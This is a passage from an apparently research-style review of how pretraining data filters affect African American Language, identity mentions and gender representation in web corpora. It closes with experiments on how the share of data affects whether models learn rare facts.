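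Of the four English filters in the audit, fastText has lasted best. *CORTEX* (2026) uses it after a faster first check, and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which documents a set of Portuguese models, follows it with a second language identifier. Ettinger and colleagues used it for Olmo 3, dropping pages with an English score below 0.65. In *AboutMe*, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages set the cut-off at 0.68, so its fastText results for Asia reflect a threshold close to one that developers still use.

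## African American Language in twelve training corpora

Deas and colleagues studied dialect more directly than the audit of school newspapers could, by looking for African American Language (AAL) in twelve openly available pretraining corpora. They counted the documents that seemed to contain it, compared C4 with and without its block list, ran 16 filters on AAL texts, and asked native speakers to judge a sample.

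### A classifier built from tweets

In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built the classifier that Deas and colleagues used. They collected 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013 with their location attached, and looked up the racial make-up of each sender's neighbourhood in census data. Their model has four vocabularies, one each for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian populations, and each vocabulary gives the probability of every word. The software assigns each word in a tweet to one of the four vocabularies based on the sender's neighbourhood and the other words in the tweet. It then updates the vocabularies and repeats the process 300 times.

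"Sholl", a spelling of "sure", was about 1,800 times as probable in the African American vocabulary as outside it. A text's AAL score is roughly the fraction of its words that the model assigns to that vocabulary.

The model does not use word order, but its AAL scores still reflected AAL grammar on Twitter. For example, the habitual "be" in "I be tripping", which marks something that happens regularly, was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with high AAL scores as in tweets by users with high white-aligned scores. Tweets with higher AAL scores were also more likely to contain such constructions.

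Deas and colleagues counted a web document as African American Language (AAL) if its AAL score was higher than its scores for the other three vocabularies, so an AAL score of 0.3 can be enough.

### AAL's share of each corpus

The table lists the researchers' findings. The two C4 shares are calculated from the counts, and the others are the published figures. For the four largest collections, they scanned a 250-gigabyte sample.

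| Corpus | Documents counted as AAL | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 684,099 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 447,032 | 0.113% |
| The Pile | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 280,604 | 0.077% |
| Dolmino-mix | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 317,178 | 0.02% |
| OpenWebText | 858 | 0.01% |
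| DCLM (sample) | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 has the highest share of African American Language and is a lightly filtered pool that developers are meant to filter further. FineWeb-Edu has the lowest share, but Deas and colleagues treat it as a baseline, so the range in their summary starts at RedPajama's 0.007%.

They compare these shares with the roughly 10% of Americans who speak AAL. The gap is large, but data selection cannot explain all of it. AAL has long been mainly spoken, and many of its speakers presumably write web pages in standard English.

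Two of the percentages estimated from samples do not match the document counts. The RedPajama-v2 sample held 176 million documents, so 684,099 AAL documents would be 0.39%, but the published figure is 0.18%, plus or minus 0.09 points. The count for Olmo-mix gives 0.13% instead of the published 0.02%. The researchers may have averaged the shares of separate files, which would give small files extra weight, but they do not explain the difference. An earlier version of the paper also counted 2,684 AAL documents in OpenWebText, three times the final number.

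### Before and after C4's block list

The two versions of C4 allow a cleaner comparison. They come from the same crawl and differ in only one step, a block list that drops any page containing a listed word. The list cut the AAL documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the whole corpus shrank from about 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of under 8%. AAL's retention rate was therefore 62.8%, against 92.4% overall:

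representation ratio = 0.628 ÷ 0.924 = 0.68

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues had already run the same classifier on the same two versions. They found that the block list removed 42% of AAL documents and 32% of documents in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Neither paper explains the five-point difference between the two AAL figures, but in both, the block list removed AAL documents at several times the general rate.

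Document length probably does not explain the loss of AAL. The word list tended to remove longer pages, which have more chances to contain a listed word. It removed under 8% of C4's documents but 21% of its tokens, so the average removed page was about 1,400 tokens long and the average surviving page about 430. But in a set of high-scoring documents from RedPajama-v2, the AAL documents were about a third shorter than the white-aligned ones.

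The calculation covers only the block list. C4's other cleaning rules had already reduced 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million, and neither study reports how much AAL those rules removed. Language identification may have removed some AAL earlier. Blodgett and colleagues found that language identifiers performed worse on AAL-aligned tweets than on white-aligned ones.

The block list also changed which features of AAL remained. Deas and colleagues used a second classifier to look for 17 grammatical constructions in documents with an AAL score above 0.3. All 17 were less frequent after filtering. The omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", had been the most common and became far less so. The researchers suggest that the list may affect some speakers more than others, since AAL varies by region and class.

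### Why the other comparisons are weaker

The corpora differ in their sources, crawl dates and methods for removing duplicates as well as their filters. Any of these could change AAL's share, so the table can't be read as a ranking of filters from mild to strict. AAL's share is about four times as high in RefinedWeb as in FineWeb, although both come entirely from Common Crawl. Only 3% of The Pile comes from Common Crawl, and the researchers scanned only the parts of The Pile that copyright does not restrict.

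The twelve corpora overlap. Dolma contains C4, for example, and 17% of all the AAL documents appear in more than one corpus. The low shares of AAL across the twelve are therefore weaker evidence than the same result from twelve separate crawls would be.

FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, so comparing the two comes closest to a second before-and-after case. AAL's share falls from about 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a representation ratio of roughly 0.03 and by far the steepest drop in these figures. However, the FineWeb figure comes from a sample of less than 0.1% of its documents. If the classifier makes more errors on ordinary web pages than on educational ones, part of the drop would be an artefact of those errors.

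Filtering may also change the kind of AAL text that remains. One document the classifier found in FineWeb-Edu quotes a speaker, in heavy dialect spelling, describing a family tonic made from roots and corn whisky. Pages like this record how someone spoke, and their writers may not speak AAL themselves. An educational filter could plausibly keep such pages, but one example cannot show how common they are.

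### How many of the documents contain AAL

All these figures depend on a classifier made for tweets. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked its results in C4 by judging 1,054 texts.

| AAL score | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found AAL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

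On Twitter, a higher score meant more AAL grammar, but in C4 it meant less AAL, probably because the classifier treats each word separately. A whole page written in AAL still consists mostly of words that all varieties of English share, which keeps its score down, while a list of rappers' names can consist almost entirely of words that the model associates with Black neighbourhoods. One such list in RedPajama scored 0.80, as did a block of repeated number signs in Olmo-mix. In The Pile, the classifier incorrectly classified some computer code as AAL.

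The confirmation rate is about 42% when weighted by the number of documents in each band. The table covers only about 60,000 of the 280,604 documents that the researchers counted as AAL in C4. The other 79% scored below 0.5, and the annotators did not check them. If 42% of those were also AAL, then AAL would make up about 0.03% of C4 instead of 0.077%. The true rate could be higher, since the confirmation rate rises as the score falls.

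The classifier must also miss some AAL. A sentence such as "He be at work when I call" has AAL grammar but contains only common English words, so a model that ignores word order is unlikely to label it AAL. Nobody has measured how many AAL pages the classifier misses, so the published shares could be too high or too low and are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. Even if C4 held ten times as much AAL as the classifier found, the share would still be below 1%.

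The C4 comparison is more reliable because the same classifier, with the same faults, produced both counts. It could still mislead if the block list removed correctly labeled AAL documents and mislabeled ones at different rates. The annotators found AAL more often among the removed documents than among the surviving ones, which suggests that the rates did differ and that the 37% understates the loss. For example, if 60% of the removed documents and 40% of the survivors were really AAL, the list would have removed 47% of the real AAL.

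### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues also tested how newer filters score AAL. They took documents from RedPajama-v2 with an AAL score of at least 0.8 and an equal number with a white-aligned score of at least 0.8. They call the language of the second set White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. The 16 filters included a language identifier, toxicity classifiers, classifiers that compare pages with reference text, a perplexity filter, and filters based on a language model's ratings, such as FineWeb-Edu's. To compare the two sets, they standardized each filter's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then averaged the scores for each set.

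Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language and toxicity filters, gave African American Language a lower average score than White Mainstream English. The paper's chart marks only nine of the 16 differences as statistically significant, so at least four of the 13 could be due to chance. The averages also don't show what share of the texts each filter would keep.

Two of the three exceptions are classifiers that use Wikipedia as their reference. This is surprising because *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* predicts that a Wikipedia standard will preserve mainly Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal register. However, three other filters also use Wikipedia, alone or mixed with other sources, and all three apparently scored AAL lower.

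The choice of documents makes both results hard to interpret. In C4, annotators found AAL in fewer than a third of the documents that scored 0.8 or more. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" set consists of search terms, track listings and artists' names, and a filter that gives such pages low scores is working as intended. This might also explain the exceptions, since Wikipedia has many articles about musicians and their albums. The test is therefore good evidence about how filters treat documents this classifier labels as AAL, but weaker evidence about how they treat the dialect.

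A second test used texts of known origin: 11,787 passages of dialogue, 10,000 hip hop lyrics and 50,000 AAL-aligned tweets. The dialogue came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which Kendall (2019), in *New Perspectives on African American Language through Public Corpora*, describes as the first public corpus of spoken AAL. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the dialogue above both the lyrics and the tweets, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. The differences may partly reflect length, since the average lyric was more than 20 times as long as the average tweet. The test also had no matching dialogue, tweets and lyrics in White Mainstream English, so it cannot show whether the filters penalize AAL.

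Most filters gave their highest scores to everyday speech, but transcripts of it are rare online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering for how AAL appears in a corpus. They could match only about 5% of C4's AAL documents to a list of popular websites. Most of the matched documents came from entertainment sites, and many others came from sites such as social media and forums.

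### Lyrics, advertising and imitation

The researchers estimated how much of the AAL in C4 consists of song lyrics by searching for runs of words that also appear in a large collection of hip hop songs. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4, and nearly 15% in the version without the block list, shared a run of at least eight tokens with a lyric. They consider this an underestimate because the collection is incomplete and spellings vary. But eight tokens may be only six or seven words, so some matches may be everyday phrases that also occur in songs. Runs of 13 tokens are stronger evidence, and they appeared in about 2% to 50% of AAL documents, depending on the corpus.

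Much of the remaining text may not come from AAL speakers either. Annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and that 70% of those were not written by a person at all. That leaves about 15% of the texts that were probably written by people who don't speak AAL natively, including forum posts and posts from corporate social media accounts that imitate AAL to sell things. These judgments are fallible, since annotators in an earlier study judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human.

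A text that seems to use a lot of AAL can be an imitation. Deas and colleagues give a CD review that scored 0.91 as an example of dense AAL, but its exaggerated spelling reads like parody, and the reviewer mentions having white friends. The annotators also identified text in other varieties, including a Bible passage in Hawaiian Creole.

The annotators then judged whether each text conveyed a stereotype of AAL or its speakers and whether it would be appropriate for a language model to generate.

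| Version of C4 | Inappropriate to generate | Reinforces stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the block list | 48.1% | 40.7% |
| With the block list | 28.9% | 24.5% |

The block list removed a good deal of text that AAL speakers disliked. The percentages are uncertain, because the annotators agreed only slightly about appropriateness (a kappa of 0.19) and not at all about stereotypes, and the researchers calculated this agreement from just 41 texts. Annotators could also rate a text as inappropriate without rating it as stereotypical. One short comment about someone drowning received the lowest possible rating for appropriateness, presumably because of a misspelled swear word, but also the lowest for stereotyping.

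### When more text means more caricature

Dropping the block list would give a developer 59% more AAL documents, but a larger proportion of them would be stereotyped or offensive. A model that learned AAL from this text might be more likely to imitate a caricature of it, so the higher representation ratio could make the portrayal of AAL speakers worse.

This does not make the block list a good filter for AAL. The annotators' percentages can be used to estimate its effect on acceptable text, if they hold for every document the classifier counted. The paper does not make clear whether the 48.1% describes the whole collection before filtering or only the removed documents, so the table shows both possibilities.

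| What the 48.1% describes | Acceptable AAL removed | Inappropriate AAL removed |
|---|---|---|
| All AAL documents before filtering | 14% | 62% |
| Only the removed documents | 30% | 50% |

In both cases, the list removed inappropriate text at a higher rate than acceptable text. But it also removed acceptable AAL at two to four times the rate for C4 as a whole. Many offensive texts survived because their writers had misspelled the listed words or replaced letters with asterisks.

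Collecting more natural AAL would avoid the choice between losing text and keeping caricatures. Deas and colleagues recommend involving AAL speakers in selecting sources and warn that collecting their writing without consent could threaten their privacy.

Text that is unsuitable for a model to write may still help it understand what people write. A model that has never seen slang or swearing could misread a user who writes that way. Models already have trouble with AAL. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared AAL and standard English versions of the same posts and found that six models changed their judgment of a post's sentiment in 13% to 48% of reliable comparisons.

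Understanding AAL and writing it are also different needs. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked Black Americans when they would want a model to write in AAL. Participants tended to prefer mainstream American English in formal settings and were more interested in AAL in informal ones. With suitable instructions and examples, models produced AAL that participants found about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech. Developers may therefore be able to improve a model's written AAL without adding much AAL to the pretraining corpus, but examples in a prompt do not ensure that the model will understand users who write in it.

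## Harm filters and mentions of gender and origin

The block list intended to remove obscene and hateful text from C4 removed over a third of the apparent African American Language (AAL). Harm filters like this one can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it, because words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in both abuse and ordinary writing.

### How an identity word sets off a filter

The simplest harm filter is a word list, which ignores context. Dodge and colleagues trace C4's list to a search engine, where it kept rude words out of the suggested searches. Leaving "sex" out of search suggestions does little harm, but filtering a corpus this way removes every page that contains the word, including pages on sex education. The vocabulary of T5, a Google model, was built from the filtered text, so the model has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

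A classifier learns from labelled examples, so in principle it can tell an insult from a discussion. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, explain why early ones often failed. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind a widely used toxicity classifier called Perspective, and trained models on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The first versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of their test comments were toxic, and if the same was true of the training comments, then

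share of comments with "gay" that were toxic = 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 = 58%

A model that labeled every comment containing the word as toxic would have been right more often than not. Fewer than 300 harmless comments contained the word, so the model had few examples from which to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used identity words harmlessly. They then tested the model on constructed sentences, half of them toxic, that differed only in the identity word. The chance that it ranked a toxic sentence above a harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, and its results on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

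The problem shrank, but *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) still found some of the same bias in a later version of Perspective's classifier that used this remedy. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 4.1% of the model-written passages that Perspective flagged contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all passages. One of the researchers read 50 passages and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% to be toxic and the rest to be unclear.

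In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services that screen online posts, including Perspective. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. They flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, but missed hateful statements without slurs. Filtering a corpus this way would remove some of a group's own writing and keep some of the hateful writing about it.

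### What the C4 block list removed

Dodge and colleagues studied 100,000 of the pages that the list had removed from C4, using an algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

To see which identities the list affected most, they searched for 22 sets of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each identity and removal. This amounts to

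PMI = log (removal rate for pages that mention the identity ÷ removal rate for all pages)

A PMI of zero means that the list removes pages mentioning the identity at the same rate as pages overall. Words for sexual orientation had the highest values. "Heterosexual" was among them, which suggests that the list removes pages for discussing sex as much as for mentioning minorities. The audit ranks identities by PMI but gives removal rates only for dialects, such as 42% for AAL.

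Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or not sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, but it indicates that the list removed ordinary writing about gay people, and that most of the removed pages that mentioned them were of the kind it was meant to catch.

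The list also missed harmful text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched C4 with a different list of toxic words and found them in 0.01% of documents, whereas a classifier flagged 5.75%. The second figure is probably too high, because a single flagged sentence was enough for a document to count, and the classifier may flag too much text that contains identity words. Still, the large gap suggests that much abuse contains no listed word.

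Removing offensive words also does not even out how the remaining text portrays different groups. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of the filtered C4 that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". About 73.2% of these words were positive near "Jewish", compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles, so it depends partly on which sources a corpus includes. Dodge and colleagues did not make the same count before filtering, so the block list's effect on the gap is unknown.

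### Seven filters and the people named in web text

The C4 audit covers one list and one crawl. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models, then compared seven filters on the same five samples of about 102,800 English documents each, taken from an August 2024 crawl. Software found people's names and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The study's "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The average sample contained 128,025 mentions of people, 79% of which referred to men.

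The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The sexual-word list was used for C4, and the fastText classifier was used for the Dolma corpus. The last two rows show quality filters built like GPT-3's.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Slur list (Hatebase) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
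| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Wikipedia quality classifier | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| WebText quality classifier | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically remove mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. The pattern is clear for the sexual-word list, the fastText classifier and profanity-check. It is weaker for the slur list, which removed mentions of post-colonial men at a slightly higher rate than mentions of Western women. For Perspective, the difference between Western women and Western men is about four mentions per sample.

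The harm filters barely changed women's share of mentions because they removed so little text. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the sexual-word list was applied. The WebText quality classifier removed far more text and removed mentions of men at higher rates, which raised women's share to 24.7%. A pipeline that used both would probably end with a larger share of women than it started with. Either filter alone leaves most of the gap between mentions of women and men that was already in the crawl.

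However, these figures understate how much the sexual-word list can remove. The researchers applied the harm filters to individual sentences, whereas C4's developers deleted every page that contained a listed word and lost 21% of the corpus's tokens.

The words that matched most often help to explain the results. They included "sex", "porn" and "nude" on the sexual-word list, and "slave", "blacks" and "married to" on the slur list, though "married to" could appear in any biography. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most, even though this was not one of the five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Among post-colonial women, "model" was one of the top five occupations only in the removed sentences. At least part of the difference between women and men therefore comes from sexual content. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such content is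 not necessarily bad, but point out that it affects very specific groups of people.

Two developers who both report using a toxicity filter may have removed mostly different text if they used different classifiers. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. Perspective, which flagged the fewest sentences, closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

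Quality filters might also remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked how many of the sentences flagged by the five harm filters passed the two quality filters.

| Quality filter | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept | Representation ratio of flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia classifier | 85% | 90.5% | 1.06 |
| WebText classifier | 55% | 69.3% | 1.26 |

The paper's text gives 93.5% instead of 90.5% for the Wikipedia classifier, which would make the ratio 1.10. With either figure, the quality filters kept flagged sentences more often than sentences in general, which raised their share of the corpus. One possible reason is that film reviews and news reports about crime contain many listed words but are fluently written.

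### Flag rates for gender and region

A second audit also counts mentions that name nobody, such as "a transgender teenager" or "two Honduran nurses". In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues searched 102,727 English documents from the same crawl for named people and for words for gender identities and nationalities. They ran four filters on the sentences: the sexual-word list, the slur list, Dolma's fastText classifier and HateBERT, a language model further trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

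| Sentences that mention | Sexual-word list | Slur list | Dolma classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Non-binary people | 66.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% | 0.1% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2% | 3.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% |
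| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% |

The rates in the table cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they do not show that the sexual-word list removes three quarters of all mentions of transgender people. In the earlier study, the same list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions of named people.

A word list's share of all flagged mentions can differ between two groups even when the list flags both groups equally often. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 mentions of each group, and the sexual-word list flags 20 mentions of each. The other filters flag 5 more mentions of the first group and 20 more of the second. The list removes 2% of each group's mentions, but it accounts for 80% of the flagged mentions of the first group (20 of 25) and 50% of those of the second (20 of 40). The second group still loses more mentions in total.

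The denominator is also a problem. The four rates in each row would add up to at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, but they add up to only about 77% for men and for cisgender people, and the paper does not explain why. The size of the real loss will remain unknown until someone runs a count on unselected text, and the gap between transgender and cisgender people on the sexual-word list is wide enough to justify one.

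Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters flag marginalized groups too often, but their figures support this only for the sexual-word list. The slur list flagged women and men equally often. It flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, which they attribute to the list's lack of words about transgender people. The Dolma classifier also flagged transgender people slightly less often, and its rate for women was only two points above its rate for men. However, it flagged 50.9% of the sentences about people questioning their gender, more than twice its rate for men. HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

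The sexual-word list flagged nearly every sentence in the set that mentioned Central America, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%. The paper gives no reason for this. Many of the sentences may come from a few adult sites or advertisements that list women by nationality. If so, the word list's figure reflects those sources more than writing about Central America in general. The study also tested three safety classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of deployed models, and these too flagged mentions of women, transgender people and Central Americans more often than mentions of the comparison groups.

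### Removing harm and removing mentions

Whether these removals are mistakes depends on what the sentences contain. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of them. The students decided whether to remove each sentence and could describe the harm that keeping or removing it might do. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged.

That figure is not an error rate for harm filters, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and these are probably harder than most. The students agreed with each other on 85% of decisions, but the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. They also judged single sentences, and a harmless sentence can come from a page that few developers would want in their training data.

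The students' explanations are more informative than the percentage. The researchers grouped the explanations by type of harm, and the table pairs the main types by subject.

| Subject | Harm if kept | Sentences | Harm if removed | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | treats sex workers as commodities | 41 | hides sex workers | 22 |
| Race | objectifies people by race | 32 | loses representation of a group | 37 |
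| Politics | slanted framing | 17 | loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | invites risky behaviour | 35 | loses practical information | 76 |
| Hate | hate speech and discrimination | 14 | loses first-person testimony | 16 |

Students sometimes judged similar sentences differently. One student objected to an advertisement for webcam performers because it sexualized sex workers. But a student wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. None of the four filters flagged either advertisement. The Dolma classifier did flag a sentence about how to examine a wart, which a student wanted to keep for people with warts.

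The filters therefore make both kinds of error, and a stricter or looser setting would reduce one but increase the other. Losing some harmless pages may hardly matter for medicine, which has plenty of text left. It matters more for a small group if much of what the web contains about it is pornography or abuse, because harmless pages are then scarce to begin with. Abandoning the filter would restore those pages and increase the group's share of the corpus. But if Dodge and colleagues' small sample is typical, more than three quarters of the restored pages mentioning "lesbian" would be offensive or sexual, so the corpus would portray lesbians more sexually than before.

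Dodge and colleagues advise against block lists altogether. They also predict that models trained on the filtered text will perform poorly on writing by and about minorities, but they did not test this in their audit.

Some developers have instead made the filters more precise. *From Data to Device* describes a German model whose developers kept the C4 approach but removed a page only if listed words exceeded 0.5% of the text. A long article on sexual health could pass this test, but a 100-word notice with one listed word would not. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that used a block list of 4.6 million websites and a score based on words in the web address. Because this filter doesn't check the page's text, it can keep a news report on same-sex marriage regardless of its wording, but it also removes harmless pages on blocked sites.

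Developers who filter with a classifier must choose a cut-off. For the multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), developers trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. Using the same percentage keeps the filter from removing a larger fraction of one language than of another just because its classifier gives higher scores, but it doesn't protect groups within a language. If a classifier scores pages too high because they contain the word for "gay", the filter will remove a disproportionate share of those pages.

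*Tucano 2 Cool*, which presents Portuguese language models, also removed documents with high toxicity scores from the training text, but published them as a separate collection. These 2.9 million documents make up less than 1% of the total. Anyone can check whether the classifier mistook ordinary writing about a group for abuse, and restore the pages it wrongly rejected.

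## What trained models lose when a kind of text is scarce

Experiments that train models on different data and test them on the scarce material can measure what a model loses. Audits of block lists and quality filters count the text that developers discard, but a model may make up for missing text with what it learns from other text, as DoReMi's large model did with scientific papers. The experiments give good evidence about rare facts but much weaker evidence about dialects and social groups.

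### A threshold for learning facts

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented people to measure exactly what a model had learned about them. Each person has a name and five attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A program picked the attributes at random and wrote each one into a sentence, using five templates per attribute. Because the facts are random, a model cannot infer them from other training text.

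The researchers mixed these biographies with FineWeb-Edu and trained models from scratch on 32 billion tokens. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly. Random guessing would succeed 0.44% of the time. The table shows the results for a model with 70 million parameters, trained with 320,000 biographies that contain 1.6 million facts.

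| Biographies' share of the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

At a share of 10%, the model read every biography about 100 times and did no better than guessing. The change was sharper in a model with 410 million parameters, trained with four times as many biographies. It recalled almost nothing at a share of 30% but 80% of the facts at 40%. Recall also jumped with model size. When the researchers held the share constant and trained progressively larger models, recall stayed near zero up to a critical size and then quickly rose above 60%.

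Longer training hardly helped. With biographies at 20% of the mix, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, repeating each biography about 3,000 times, and recall stayed near zero. Training for longer on the same mix repeats everything equally, so a developer who wants a model to learn scarce material has to raise its share of the mix, for example by repeating it more often than other text.

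Shares of 20% or 40% are far larger than any rare subject has in a real corpus, but the frequency of each fact matters more than the size of the collection it belongs to. When these biographies make up 20% of the training text, each of their 1.6 million facts accounts for only about one eight-millionth of it.

### Where a model's capacity goes

Lack of capacity did not cause the small model's failure. Earlier experiments showed that a well-trained model can store about 2 bits of information per parameter, which is 140 million bits for this model. Storing the five attributes of one invented person takes about 46 bits, so storing them for all 320,000 people takes about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of the model's capacity.

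Gu and colleagues explain the result by comparing training to packing a knapsack. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mix, so an ideal learner would use each unit of capacity where it lowers that average most. Let r be the biographies' share of the mix and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit of information about any of these facts lowers the average loss by the same amount, r × p.

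The gain from web text shrinks as the model grows, because the most useful patterns come first. Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text follows a power law, as it usually does in practice:

web loss = C + A × M^(−α)

Here M is the capacity used for web text, and C, A and α are constants. The slope of this curve gives the gain from one more unit of capacity. The learner should therefore begin storing facts only when

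r × p > (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1)

Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on web text by 3 or the loss on biographies by 10. If biographies make up 20% of the mix, using the unit for web text lowers the overall loss by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, while using it for facts from biographies lowers it by 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, so the model stores no facts. At a share of 25%, the reductions are 2.25 and 2.5, so the model starts storing facts. Each further fact lowers the loss by the same amount, so capacity keeps moving to facts until the model has either stored them all or taken so much capacity from web text that the two gains are equal. This is why recall stays flat and then climbs steeply as the share of biographies grows.

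*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reaches a similar conclusion using another simple model, a linear one that must learn several unrelated tasks but may have room for only some of them. In the simplest case, if three equally strong tasks make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the data and the model has room for two, the best it can do is ignore the rarest. A model with room for all three can learn each without harming the others.

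### How the threshold falls as models grow

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α+1)

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, from very common to very rare, and made the whole set 1% of the training mix. For models of several sizes, they found the frequency at which recall fell below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. The models' loss on web text gave an α of 0.283, so the theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, reasonably close to the measured value.

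Cutting the text about two subjects by the same proportion can leave what a model learns about the common one unchanged and nearly eliminate what it learns about the rare one. Suppose that a model of 1 billion parameters learns facts that occur at least 20 times per billion tokens, and that facts about a small town occur 30 times and facts about a capital city 300 times. A filter with a representation ratio of 0.6 for both subjects reduces these figures to 18 and 180. The model then learns hardly anything about the town but as much as before about the capital. With the measured exponent, doubling the model's size divides the threshold by about 2.2, to about 9, so the larger model would still learn both.

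Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is consistent with this pattern. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models on 14,000 questions about people, places and works, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each subject appears online. Within each family, larger models reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects than smaller models did, and the relation between model size and popularity was again close to a power law. These results cannot establish the cause, because popular subjects may differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as how consistently people write about them. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that performance drops more than proportionally as knowledge gets rarer.

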